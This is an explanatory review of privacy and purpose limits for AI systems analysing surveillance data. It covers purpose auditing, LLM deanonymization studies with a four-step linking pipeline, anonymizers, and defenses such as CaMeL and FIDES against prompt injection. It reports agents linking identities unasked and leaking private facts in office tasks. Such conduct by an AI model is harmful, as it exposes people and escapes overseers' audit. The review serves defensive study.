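*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) adds a method in which users label each request with its purpose and the system checks whether their role entitles them to claim that purpose. The check can be quite specific. For instance, it might let marketing staff claim "service updates" only if sending them is part of their job, and only between nine and five.

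This is useful where purposes follow job roles, since a payroll clerk who cannot claim a medical purpose cannot open medical files. But it checks only whether the user is allowed to claim the stated purpose. The analyst in the protest case is allowed to claim "foreign influence" while asking who is organizing Saturday's protest, and the system would treat that question exactly like the proper one about foreign money. The 2004 paper also sets aside how information flows after release, so a label on a message does not automatically carry over to a paragraph that a model writes from it.

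### What a log can prove about purpose

If the system cannot verify a purpose in advance, an auditor might try to verify it afterward, which requires a definition of acting for a purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose, whether or not the plan succeeds.

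They tested this definition on 187 people with a story about a hospital that may share records only for treatment. Most people judged whether a case worker had obeyed this policy by the worker's plan, not by the result. When the worker shared a record to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95 percent said the worker had obeyed the policy. When the worker only wanted to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71 percent said the worker had broken it.

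Their auditing method has five steps:

1. Model the work: the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and a score for how well each action serves the permitted purpose.
2. Calculate the best total score that someone could expect from each situation, counting later rewards for less than immediate ones.
3. Work out from the log which sequences of situations and actions could have produced it.
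4. Check every action in each sequence. It must belong to a best plan for the purpose and must achieve more than stopping would.
5. If no sequence passes, the log rules out the purpose. If at least one passes, the audit is inconclusive.

In symbols, the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ t(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′. Here *r* is the immediate score, *t* is the probability of reaching s′, *V\** is the best value available from there, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. An action passes if its value equals V*(s) and, unless the action is to stop, is greater than zero.

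The researchers' main example is a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to the physician's own private practice. In their model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90 percent of the time. If the log shows that the X-ray was enough and the physician sent it anyway, sending it only delayed the diagnosis, so treatment cannot have been the sole purpose. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best plan for both treatment and profit, so the log looks the same whichever purpose the physician had. The researchers therefore consider proving compliance "practically impossible".

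In the protest case, the agent's follow-up search on the bus sender's address passes the test for the permitted purpose, because the sender may know whether a foreign government is paying. The search would also pass if the auditor scored actions by how well they identify organizers, so the auditor cannot tell from the log which purpose the analyst had.

Suppose the follow-up search returns a receipt showing that the church paid for the buses, and the auditor's model counts this as a complete answer. Say a complete answer scores 10 and each additional step multiplies the score by 0.9. Reporting immediately scores 10, while searching for the volunteers' addresses first scores 9. If the log contains the extra search, the auditor can therefore rule out funding as the only purpose. But if the auditor believes the search could improve the answer enough to score 12 before the multiplier, searching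 first scores 10.8, and the same log is inconclusive. The verdict can depend on how much more the auditor thinks there was to learn, which an analyst under investigation would dispute.

The method also needs a full log, because a question and answer alone would fit so many sequences that an auditor could hardly ever rule anything out.

A rule that forbids one purpose, such as identifying organizers, reverses the test. The analyst passes if the log is inconsistent with every best plan for that purpose. But people don't always choose the best plan, so this test can clear someone who pursued the forbidden purpose clumsily. The test for permitted purposes can likewise flag an honest analyst who searched badly.

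Mixed motives also make it hard to identify the purpose of an action. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, describe a traveler with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. Driving would be better for either trip alone, but the traveler doesn't have time to drive to both and so flies. Neither purpose alone explains the flights. An analyst who has a proper assignment and also wants to know who runs a protest is in a similar position.

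The 2011 report concludes that organizations should remove the opportunity to act on a hidden motive, because they often cannot detect one. A hospital can ban referrals to a physician's own practice or require a second opinion. An intelligence agency could require a second analyst with no stake in the investigation to approve each search on an American's address.

### Free-text questions to a model

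The older results assume that questions come in a few known types, such as sums and maximums, so that software can calculate what each answer would reveal. They also assume that someone has listed the secrets in advance. Neither assumption holds when an analyst can ask a model anything. The answer to "Who is organizing the protest?" may not be in any single record, and a model can combine the messages with general knowledge from outside the database. No auditor can check what would follow from every set of messages that fits the model's earlier answers.

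Differential privacy's guarantee does not depend on what else the user knows, which is an advantage with language models. But in a store of messages, it is unclear what counts as one person's data. For example, deleting everything the bus organizer wrote would leave other people's messages about the organizer.

The method for auditing purposes scales poorly. Tschantz and colleagues tested it on a physician who chooses between studying and reading patients' records. With two patients, their unoptimized program took from 13 seconds to nearly five minutes to calculate when reading a record was justified. With three, it took from 45 minutes to 12 hours. An investigation in which any message might lead to another has far more possible situations. The researchers suggest a more realistic use, which is to model typical cases in advance and turn the results into simple rules. For a hospital where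 a physician had a one in 10,000 chance of seeing a given patient next, reading that patient's record was justified only if it helped about 9,700 times as much as studying. A manual could tell physicians not to read a record unless they have reason to expect the patient. An agency could similarly require a new justification for any search after the original question has been answered.

The basic warnings of inference control still apply, because they do not depend on the form of the question. Answers that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined, even across conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) finds that sensitive connections nobody stated to an agent can emerge from several sessions taken together. A system that judges each answer separately would miss them. Refusals also reveal information, whether they come from a database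 or a chatbot.

Recent theory also sets a limit on output filters, which read a model's finished answer and block it if it breaks the rules. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no filter with limited computing time can catch every harmful output. For any model whose outputs vary enough, someone could build an adversarial version whose harmful answers such a filter cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result in a more general framework. An agency therefore cannot offer a filter as a guarantee, but because the proof concerns a model built to get past the filter, it doesn't imply that filters on an ordinary office assistant would often fail.

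A stronger guarantee is possible if the restriction comes before the model reads anything. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies a standard from computer security called noninterference. Let D and D′ be two databases that agree on every record that policy P authorizes for question *q*, and may differ in all the others. The system meets the standard if

D ≡ D′ (under P and q) implies that M(D, q) and M(D′, q) have the same distribution

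where M(D, q) is the system's output. In other words, unauthorized records make no difference at all to the answer, while authorized ones can be used exactly. This makes the standard suitable for questions about named people, where differential privacy is not. A language model does not have this property automatically. Designers have to build it in, for example by giving the model only the authorized records. In role-playing tests, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that models stopped using hidden facts altogether once their input left those facts out.

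Noninterference works well when different purposes need different records. A benefits assistant that never receives medical files cannot reveal what is in them, although it may still guess. Noninterference helps much less in the protest case, where answering the proper and improper questions requires many of the same messages. A system authorized to read those messages for the proper question can satisfy noninterference and still name the organizers in its answer.

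## Experiments on what models infer from data with names removed

Protecting identities is harder with masking than with noninterference, because the model still receives the text with only the name removed. Outside researchers cannot test whether a model can identify the person behind a label such as "USP1" in classified reports, so they have run tests on forum posts, interviews, court rulings and medical notes.

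### Guessing facts about a writer

An early study, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), tested whether models could guess people's personal attributes, without trying to name them. It used 5,814 comments from 520 profiles on Reddit, a discussion site where people usually post under pseudonyms. Nine models guessed eight attributes, including age, income, location and occupation. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was right on its first guess 85.5 percent of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving maneuver that points to Melbourne. The models worked 240 times faster than human readers would, at about a hundredth of the cost.

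The researchers then ran a commercial tool that deleted places, names, organizations, dates and ages from the comments. GPT-4 still got the commenter's location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent. The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the attributes that human readers found easiest, but by less than 8 on the hardest.

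The researchers wrote the answer key by reading each profile and recording what they believed about its owner, and they left out the answers they were least sure of. The 85.5 percent figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who may make the same mistakes as the model. It also provides little evidence about people whose comments gave those readers no clues.

### Linking an account to a person

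A few attributes can be enough to identify someone. In the best-known older demonstration, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix film ratings with public reviews on IMDb. Their method needed data that was already structured. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to ordinary prose.

Their main test linked LinkedIn, where people list their careers under their real names, to the technology forum Hacker News. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had posted the link on their own forum accounts. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from those accounts and searched for them in a pool of about 89,000. The system worked in four steps:

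1. A model summarized what each person had revealed about themselves.
2. For each LinkedIn profile, the system used embeddings to find the 100 forum accounts closest in meaning.
3. One model picked the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the system dropped any guess below a threshold.

Precision and recall describe the results. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly finds. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

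| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because the older method was designed for film ratings and was tested here on a list of 332 professional attributes. It does much better on film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and classical matching on the Netflix data, with very few ratings per person. The agents identified 79.2 percent of people and classical matching 56.0 percent. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked people without being asked, so this could happen even when an analyst asks only a proper question.

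People are much easier to match across forums when they have written more. When Lermen and colleagues matched users across Reddit's film forums at 90 percent precision, they identified 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The researchers also gave an agent summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 owners correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

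All these Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful about what they revealed than someone trying to hide. The researchers accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to ordinary users, since a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about them. Even if that is true, the effect of a given rate of wrong guesses can depend heavily on how many people the system checks.

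### A small error rate in a large population

Suppose an agency has anonymous messages from 100 protest organizers and checks them against every resident in a file. The system correctly matches 45 of the organizers and wrongly matches one in 1,000 other residents.

If the file covers 1,000 people, including all 100 organizers, the system produces 45 correct matches and about one false one, for a precision of 98 percent. If the file covers 10 million people, the system is just as accurate about each person, but it produces about 10,000 false matches along with the same 45 correct ones, and its precision falls below half a percent.

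Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people checked who have a true match, and R is recall. W is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong person, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it picks anyone. In the example, R is 0.45, F is 0.001, and W is set to zero for simplicity. Only π changes, from one in 10 to one in 100,000.

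In the LinkedIn test, π was 1, because every profile had a match in the pool. When an agency screens a whole population, π is close to 0.

The researchers examined rare matches in another test. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the two, after adding 5,000 users whose later part was missing from the pool. They estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method with a strict threshold would find at least 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed would be correct.

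A test on 5,000 people is too small to support that estimate. When matches are this rare, 90 percent precision allows only about one false match per million people without a match. Even if the system made no false matches in the test, its actual false-match rate could plausibly be one in 2,000, which would put precision below 2 percent.

A long list of false matches may do less damage than a short one, because officials who receive 10,000 names will probably realize that most are wrong but might act on a single name with a high confidence score. None of these experiments tracked what people did with a wrong match.

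### Interviews with known and unknown speakers

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly. In both studies the researchers had to judge the matches themselves, since only the participants could have confirmed them.

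*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models on 822 artificial interviews so that the right answers would be reliably known. A model wrote the interviews from web pages about real people, all of whom had identified themselves on Reddit. The best models named the right person in about 48 percent of them. When the researchers searched all 1,250 real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent. That search used a smaller model, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of people, since everyone in the artificial set had a public web page that supplied details for the interview. The 48 percent figure is therefore a reasonable warning for people with a public profile, but it is a poor estimate of the risk to anyone else.

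With web search turned off, three of the models still named 15 to 28 percent of the subjects from what they had learned in training. Cutting a model off from the internet, as a classified network would, therefore doesn't stop it from recognizing people who are well documented.

Wen and Li tested masking on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. A standard tool that masks names and similar terms lowered the average success rate from 75.1 to 62.0 percent, but 85.3 percent of the interviews were still solved by at least one of the 12 model setups. The tool changed only 0.42 percent of the characters and left in place the ordinary phrases that identified people, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

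An instruction not to identify anyone worked better, cutting average success to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches, which a reviewer could not tell from a log of the answers alone.

When a model missed the right name even though it was in the search results, it named another specific person 81.6 percent of the time. Keeping only high-confidence guesses helped a lot, but 3 to 11 percent of those guesses were still wrong for the six strongest setups.

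### Court rulings and medical notes

Court rulings are closer to government records, and the first large test on them was reassuring. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which knows the real names and checked the plausible guesses. The models identified one person across 7,673 anonymized rulings. The researchers also took seven rulings whose subjects they had already identified by hand and gave GPT-4 a searchable store of news articles, including relevant ones. GPT-4 named five of the seven subjects. These cases were hand-picked and the models are now old, but the experiment suggests that the rulings were safe mainly because the models lacked the right articles.

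*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) measured how the documents available to a model affect re-identification, using 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A small model filled in the masked words with help from a searchable store of documents. It recovered 5 to 8 percent of direct identifiers, such as names, when the store held summaries, legal reports and similar background, and up to 81.5 percent when the store held the original judgments.

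The researchers treat the second case, in which the store contains the answers, as a worst-case scenario. An intelligence agency could face the same situation, because when it masks a name in a report, it may also keep the raw message that contains the name. If an analyst's model can search both, it can use the masked report to find the raw message. Protection then depends almost entirely on controls on what the model may retrieve.

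In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often an attacker with a complete list of patients could match a note to the right person after names and other identifiers had been removed. They used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. Software first removed the identifiers that US health privacy rules list, and a small model then predicted six facts from each note, such as the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance. The researchers picked at random from the patients who fitted those predictions. At best, this found the right patient 0.34 percent of the time, about 37 times as often as always guessing the most common values.

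The attack was still wrong more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers call 0.34 percent conservative, because a real attacker could use other information to narrow the group instead of picking at random. On the other hand, they assumed that the attacker had the full patient database, which few outsiders would have but a government health agency might.

None of these numbers measures how often a model could identify people in intelligence data. Intercepted messages may be short, translated or deliberately vague, and many of the people in them have no public profile, which should make identification harder. But an agency may also hold phone numbers, contact lists or purchased location data, which the forum studies did not include and which would make identification much easier.

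### Models as anonymizers

The same abilities can also help protect people's identities. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao et al., 2026) tested 12 anonymization tools on artificial texts based on US census data, then had a model try to re-identify the people described. It counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other facts to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people in the country. The average re-identification risk was 44 percent when the text gave identifiers in their standard form and 69 percent when it gave them in unusual forms. Tools built on language models handled the unusual forms better and removed less of the harmless text.

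*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), by the team behind the 2023 Reddit study, tests a method in which a model guesses facts about the writer, rewrites the text to block those guesses, and repeats. The method protected every attribute tested better than conventional tools did. But it checks only for a fixed list of attributes, and a person may be recognizable from something not on the list.

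*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system that rewrites text to make the speaker harder to identify. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the speaker. AURA then produces several rewrites of the passages containing those details and favors the one that reveals least. The researchers used three models as attackers to test AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that agents had already linked to a person or a small group.

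| Method | Interviews re-identified, of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard name removal | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Earlier model-based anonymizer | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The last row shows the theoretical trade-off in practice, since the noise that hid every speaker also left nothing worth reading. AURA's output is far more useful, but the method has no mathematical guarantee, so a stronger model might identify people whom these three attackers missed.

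Simply asking a model to anonymize a text is much less reliable. After a single rewriting request, attackers still identified 11 to 33 of the 53 speakers. *Anonpsy* (2026) reports a similar weakness with psychiatric case histories. Human raters scored the risk of ordinary model rewrites at an average of 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.54 for a more structured method.

Rewriting can also change what a document says. In the AURA study, human raters compared 122 rewrites with the originals and judged 86.9 percent faithful. That rate might be acceptable for an interview archive, but it would be a serious problem in an intelligence report, where about one passage in eight could mislead the reader.

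Also, AURA's attackers could search only the public web. An analyst whose model can access the unmasked messages has a much easier task, and rewriting the report does not change those messages.

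## Experiments on technical controls over what a model may retrieve and say

The surest way to keep a model from using an unmasked message is to never give it the message. Ordinary software can enforce this when it fetches records, before the model reads anything. Once the model has the message, the agency can still restrict where the model sends it, or rely on the model not to reveal it. If the agency has already trained a model on the message, it has to withdraw the model or try to remove what the model learned.

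### Permissions at retrieval

Most document systems attach to each file a list of the people or groups who may open it. A retrieval system can store that list with the embedding of each passage from the file. When an analyst asks a question, the software discards every passage the analyst may not open and then ranks the rest. If the software instead picks the twenty closest passages first and then discards the forbidden ones, an analyst who receives only four can infer that sixteen other relevant passages exist.

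An agency can also build separate indexes, such as one for finished reports and one for raw messages, and connect each assistant only to the indexes its users need. This is cruder, but it still works when someone sets a single file's access list incorrectly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes finer methods, including one that rechecks authorization each time a system follows a link from one record to another. According to the survey, such protections commonly make retrieval slower, less accurate or less useful.

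Agents complicate the checks because they can often reach the same fact by several routes. An agent that is not allowed to open a raw message might find its contents in a colleague's notes or get them from another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission for one route does not necessarily cover another. The software therefore has to check every protected operation, including those that a single action triggers in other tools.

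The software also has to check who will read the answer. Suppose an analyst with access to raw messages asks an assistant to draft a memo for a colleague without that access. If the software checks only the analyst's access, the contents of a raw message can end up in the memo. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that the model should receive only documents that every participant may read, unless the person who controls the documents explicitly agrees to share more. They work at Microsoft and wrote about company assistants, but the same problem arises in a government agency.

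Ordinary code applies this rule, so it doesn't have an error rate in the way a model does. Its weak point is the access lists, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong.

Records easily lose their access permissions when a model summarizes them. If a model reads 50 messages and writes a weekly summary, the software may save the summary as a new document with the access list of the folder where it is saved. People who couldn't open any of the 50 messages may then be able to read what was in them. The safe fix is to restrict the summary to people who are allowed to read all 50 messages, but that could leave very few readers or none.

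Training causes the same loss and is much harder to undo. Bhatt and colleagues propose letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document it was trained on. Suppose analysts A and B may read the protest messages, and analysts B and C may read a set of bank records. Only B could use a model trained on both sets. A could also use a model trained on the messages alone, but it would contain nothing from the bank records. Finding the largest combination of people and documents that satisfies this rule is computationally hard, so the researchers use a shortcut that tries each existing access list in turn. Microsoft has built an early version of this approach into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

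Document permissions do not distinguish between two analysts in the same unit with the same clearance, because access lists record who may see a document but not why someone wants to see it. Suppose one analyst is investigating whether foreign money is behind Saturday's protest, while the other dislikes the protesters and wants to know who they are. The software checks both against the same access lists and gives both the message about the bus.

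An agency can tie access more closely to purpose by granting it for each assignment. For the foreign-funding investigation, it could build a temporary index of messages that a suspected foreign official sent or received. The index would exclude the message about the bus unless such an official had sent or received it, and the second analyst, who has no assignment, would have no index. However, the first analyst would miss money that reached the organizers through an unknown intermediary. Such gaps may well be acceptable in routine work, where staff know in advance which records they need, but they are harder to accept in an investigation, where staff often don't know.

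*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) narrows access further, for each request. Its software turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate and blocks any tool that the request does not justify, even one the agent is normally allowed to use. For example, a question about who is organizing the protest would not justify sending an email, but it would justify a search, because the analyst asked for one. The paper describes the certificate as evidence for a single decision about an action, not as proof that every later use of the data fits a purpose.

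### Labels that travel with the data

An access list controls whether a record can be retrieved, but not what happens to its contents afterwards. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as an agent copies, combines or rewrites the data. Before the agent takes an action, such as sending an email, ordinary code that the model cannot overrule compares the labels with a policy and allows or blocks the action.

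A common label is the set of people who may read the data. If an agent combines *x* and *y* into *z*, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

One label records who may read each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one message and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Applying this rule automatically keeps a summary from revealing a message to someone who may not read it. A second label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and anything that draws on an untrusted source is also labeled untrusted. It is a defense against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email or web page so that an agent reads it and treats it as an instruction.

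*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace precisely which inputs shaped which part of a language model's output, so the software has to assume that the output carries the labels of every input. An agent that reads one untrusted email may therefore be unable to take any important action for the rest of its task.

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid much of this by splitting the work between two models. A planner chooses the steps without seeing the untrusted text, which it refers to by a variable name such as *email_1*. A second model reads the text but cannot use any tools. CaMeL's planner (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole plan before any data is fetched. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one step at a time. Its planner may open a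 variable if it has to, but then works under tighter restrictions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks planted in the data the agent reads. The attack counts below are those left after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand. The other columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

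| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack on both agents, so FIDES's contribution is to recover some of the work that the checks would otherwise block. On a simple average of the four settings, task completion still falls from 84 percent for the plain agent without checks to 50 percent for FIDES with them. Many banking tasks failed as intended, because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With a stronger model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead in task completion over the plain agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to about 16.

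The comparison with an unchecked agent is somewhat unfair to these designs, since in practice a person often has to approve that agent's important actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks that an agent could finish without asking anyone for approval. With o3-mini as the model, a plain agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, FIDES finished 50.1 percent, and its successor Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1 percent. People should also be more likely to consider each request for approval carefully when there are fewer of them.

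*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), another successor, offers ways to continue after a block. An agent can open a temporary branch to read risky data. The restrictions stay in the branch, and only a short answer in a fixed format comes back. An outside authority can also approve a blocked action, but the approval covers only that exact action. In tests, APPA completed 64.2 to 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

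CaMeL has proved harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), agents built this way kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. The planner has to plan for what might appear on the screen without seeing it, so its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. Investigations seem closer to the screen tasks than to AgentDojo, because an analyst usually has to read the results of one search before choosing the next.

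AgentDojo may no longer be hard enough. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer design on the benchmark's Slack tasks, and every model tested resisted all 105 attacks under both designs, even with the policy checks turned off. This test can therefore no longer measure how much the checks add. Both designs still kept untrusted text away from the planner, so the result doesn't show that such defenses are unnecessary.

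These controls may interfere more with useful work as the system grows. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of agents that pass data to one another and measures how "sensitive" labels spread, an effect known as label creep. In one experiment, five agents made 20 tool calls, four of which introduced sensitive data. The share of calls that touched a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher when the agents sent everything through a central coordinator than when they could communicate directly. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents, although the number of connections to monitor then grew quickly. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how labels spread under fixed rules but does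 not measure how much work a real agency would lose.

A system therefore needs a way to remove labels, and whoever removes them has to judge whether a release is proper. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let Prudentia ask for data to be declared less confidential, because the right answer depends so much on the situation. Instead, a person has to approve each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. This would block less, but an estimate gives a weaker guarantee than a rule, particularly for a fact as small as a name.

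Like access lists, the reader labels in these systems do not stop a user from misusing data they are allowed to read. FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeL all treat the user as trustworthy and outside data as the threat. The tested version of FIDES does not check replies to the user, because the researchers considered them harmless. APPA does check whether the user may read an answer, but the analyst in the protest case may read everything.

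An agency could label each record with its permitted purposes instead of its permitted readers. When the software combines records, the result's label would keep only the purposes they all share. The method allows this because it requires only that the software can combine any two labels in a consistent way. Unlike older purpose labels for databases, these would stay attached to the data as it moves. *Purpose IR* does something similar for the notes an agent saves, but the systems tested on AgentDojo don't label data by purpose.

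In the protest example, purpose labels would provide real but limited protection. If each of the twenty passages carries the label "foreign intelligence only", the paragraph that names three organizers inherits it, and the code blocks attempts to email that paragraph to a city police department or copy it into an unrelated file. The analyst with the improper motive still reads the paragraph, because that analyst is also entitled to claim a foreign intelligence purpose.

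Another feature of FIDES might be more useful. The planner can require the second model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and the code treats such answers as less risky because they carry little information. An agency could let the analyst ask whether any message mentions payment by a foreign government and receive only "yes", "no" or "unclear". None of these answers could name who is organizing the protest. The analyst would still need a separate procedure for seeing the evidence after a "yes", and could recover names by asking about one person at a time unless the agency limited such questions. Costa and colleagues left fixed-form answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them, so there is little evidence on how well investigators could work this way.

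### Restrictions the model must apply

The main argument for using a language model to enforce a purpose limit is that it can distinguish the question about foreign money from the question about organizers, which ordinary code cannot easily do. An agency can write the limit into the model's instructions, a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or a second model, called a classifier, can read each question or answer and block any that break the limit.

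Researchers have mostly tested this ability using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but passing it to an employer would violate those norms. A full description of a flow includes who the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what condition.

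*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built 493 scenarios from these five elements. In one, an assistant with access to John's calendar helps him write to his manager, and the calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a new job. The leading models usually answered correctly when asked whether sharing such a fact would be acceptable. But when they had to write the message, with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.68 percent of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69 percent. Those models are now old, but the gap between their answers and their actions is a good reason to test what models do with records as well as how they answer questions about rules.

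Agents with a memory face the problem repeatedly. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 facts each. A fact could be necessary for one task, such as a loan application, but inappropriate for another. The paper reports that leading models improperly revealed up to 69 percent of such facts.

Training can reduce this leakage. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small open model on the same benchmark and counted a fact as leaked if the model had ever revealed it improperly. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had leaked about 26 percent of the facts, while a version trained to judge each context stayed below 5 percent. Even so, one improper disclosure can harm someone, and a government assistant would carry out far more than 48 tasks.

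The newest test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers much stronger models. It gave 12 agents 936 office tasks involving email, documents, calendars and similar applications. Each agent combined a model with a software framework that runs it, and five of the 12 appear here. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate to send to the hiring manager. An agent running GPT-6 Astra came across the candidate's background check and included it in the update, although the task did not require it.

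| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenClaw) | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 (OpenClaw) | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google ADK) | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These percentages overstate how often the agents would leak information in everyday use. The researchers kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and they had worded the tasks to encourage unnecessary detail without asking for it. They also did not give the agents the privacy rules that applied. The test therefore measures the agents' own judgment when a task encourages them to share too much, and an agent with a clear written rule might do better. The comparisons between agents are more informative.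 All of them completed nearly all the tasks, so general ability does not explain the large differences in leakage, and the same model leaked more in one framework than in another. An agency would need to test the complete system it plans to use more than once.

The type of information leaked also matters for surveillance records. Across the 12 agents, credit card details leaked an average of 17.1 percent of the time, Social Security numbers 29.4 percent, travel bookings 76.5 percent, and personal preferences 84.7 percent. Models seem to detect information that looks sensitive in any setting but miss information that is sensitive only because of who receives it, such as a message about a bus that needs room for banners.

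*PrivacyFlow* (2026) has an agent check its plan before acting by considering who will receive each piece of information and what they could infer from it. This cut privacy failures at individual steps by 53 to 80 percent, but it also reduced usefulness by an amount that varied between models. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that even harmless fine-tuning, for example to make a model more helpful, can make the model worse at judging which remembered facts belong in which setting. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency that adapts a model to its own work would therefore have to repeat its privacy tests afterward.

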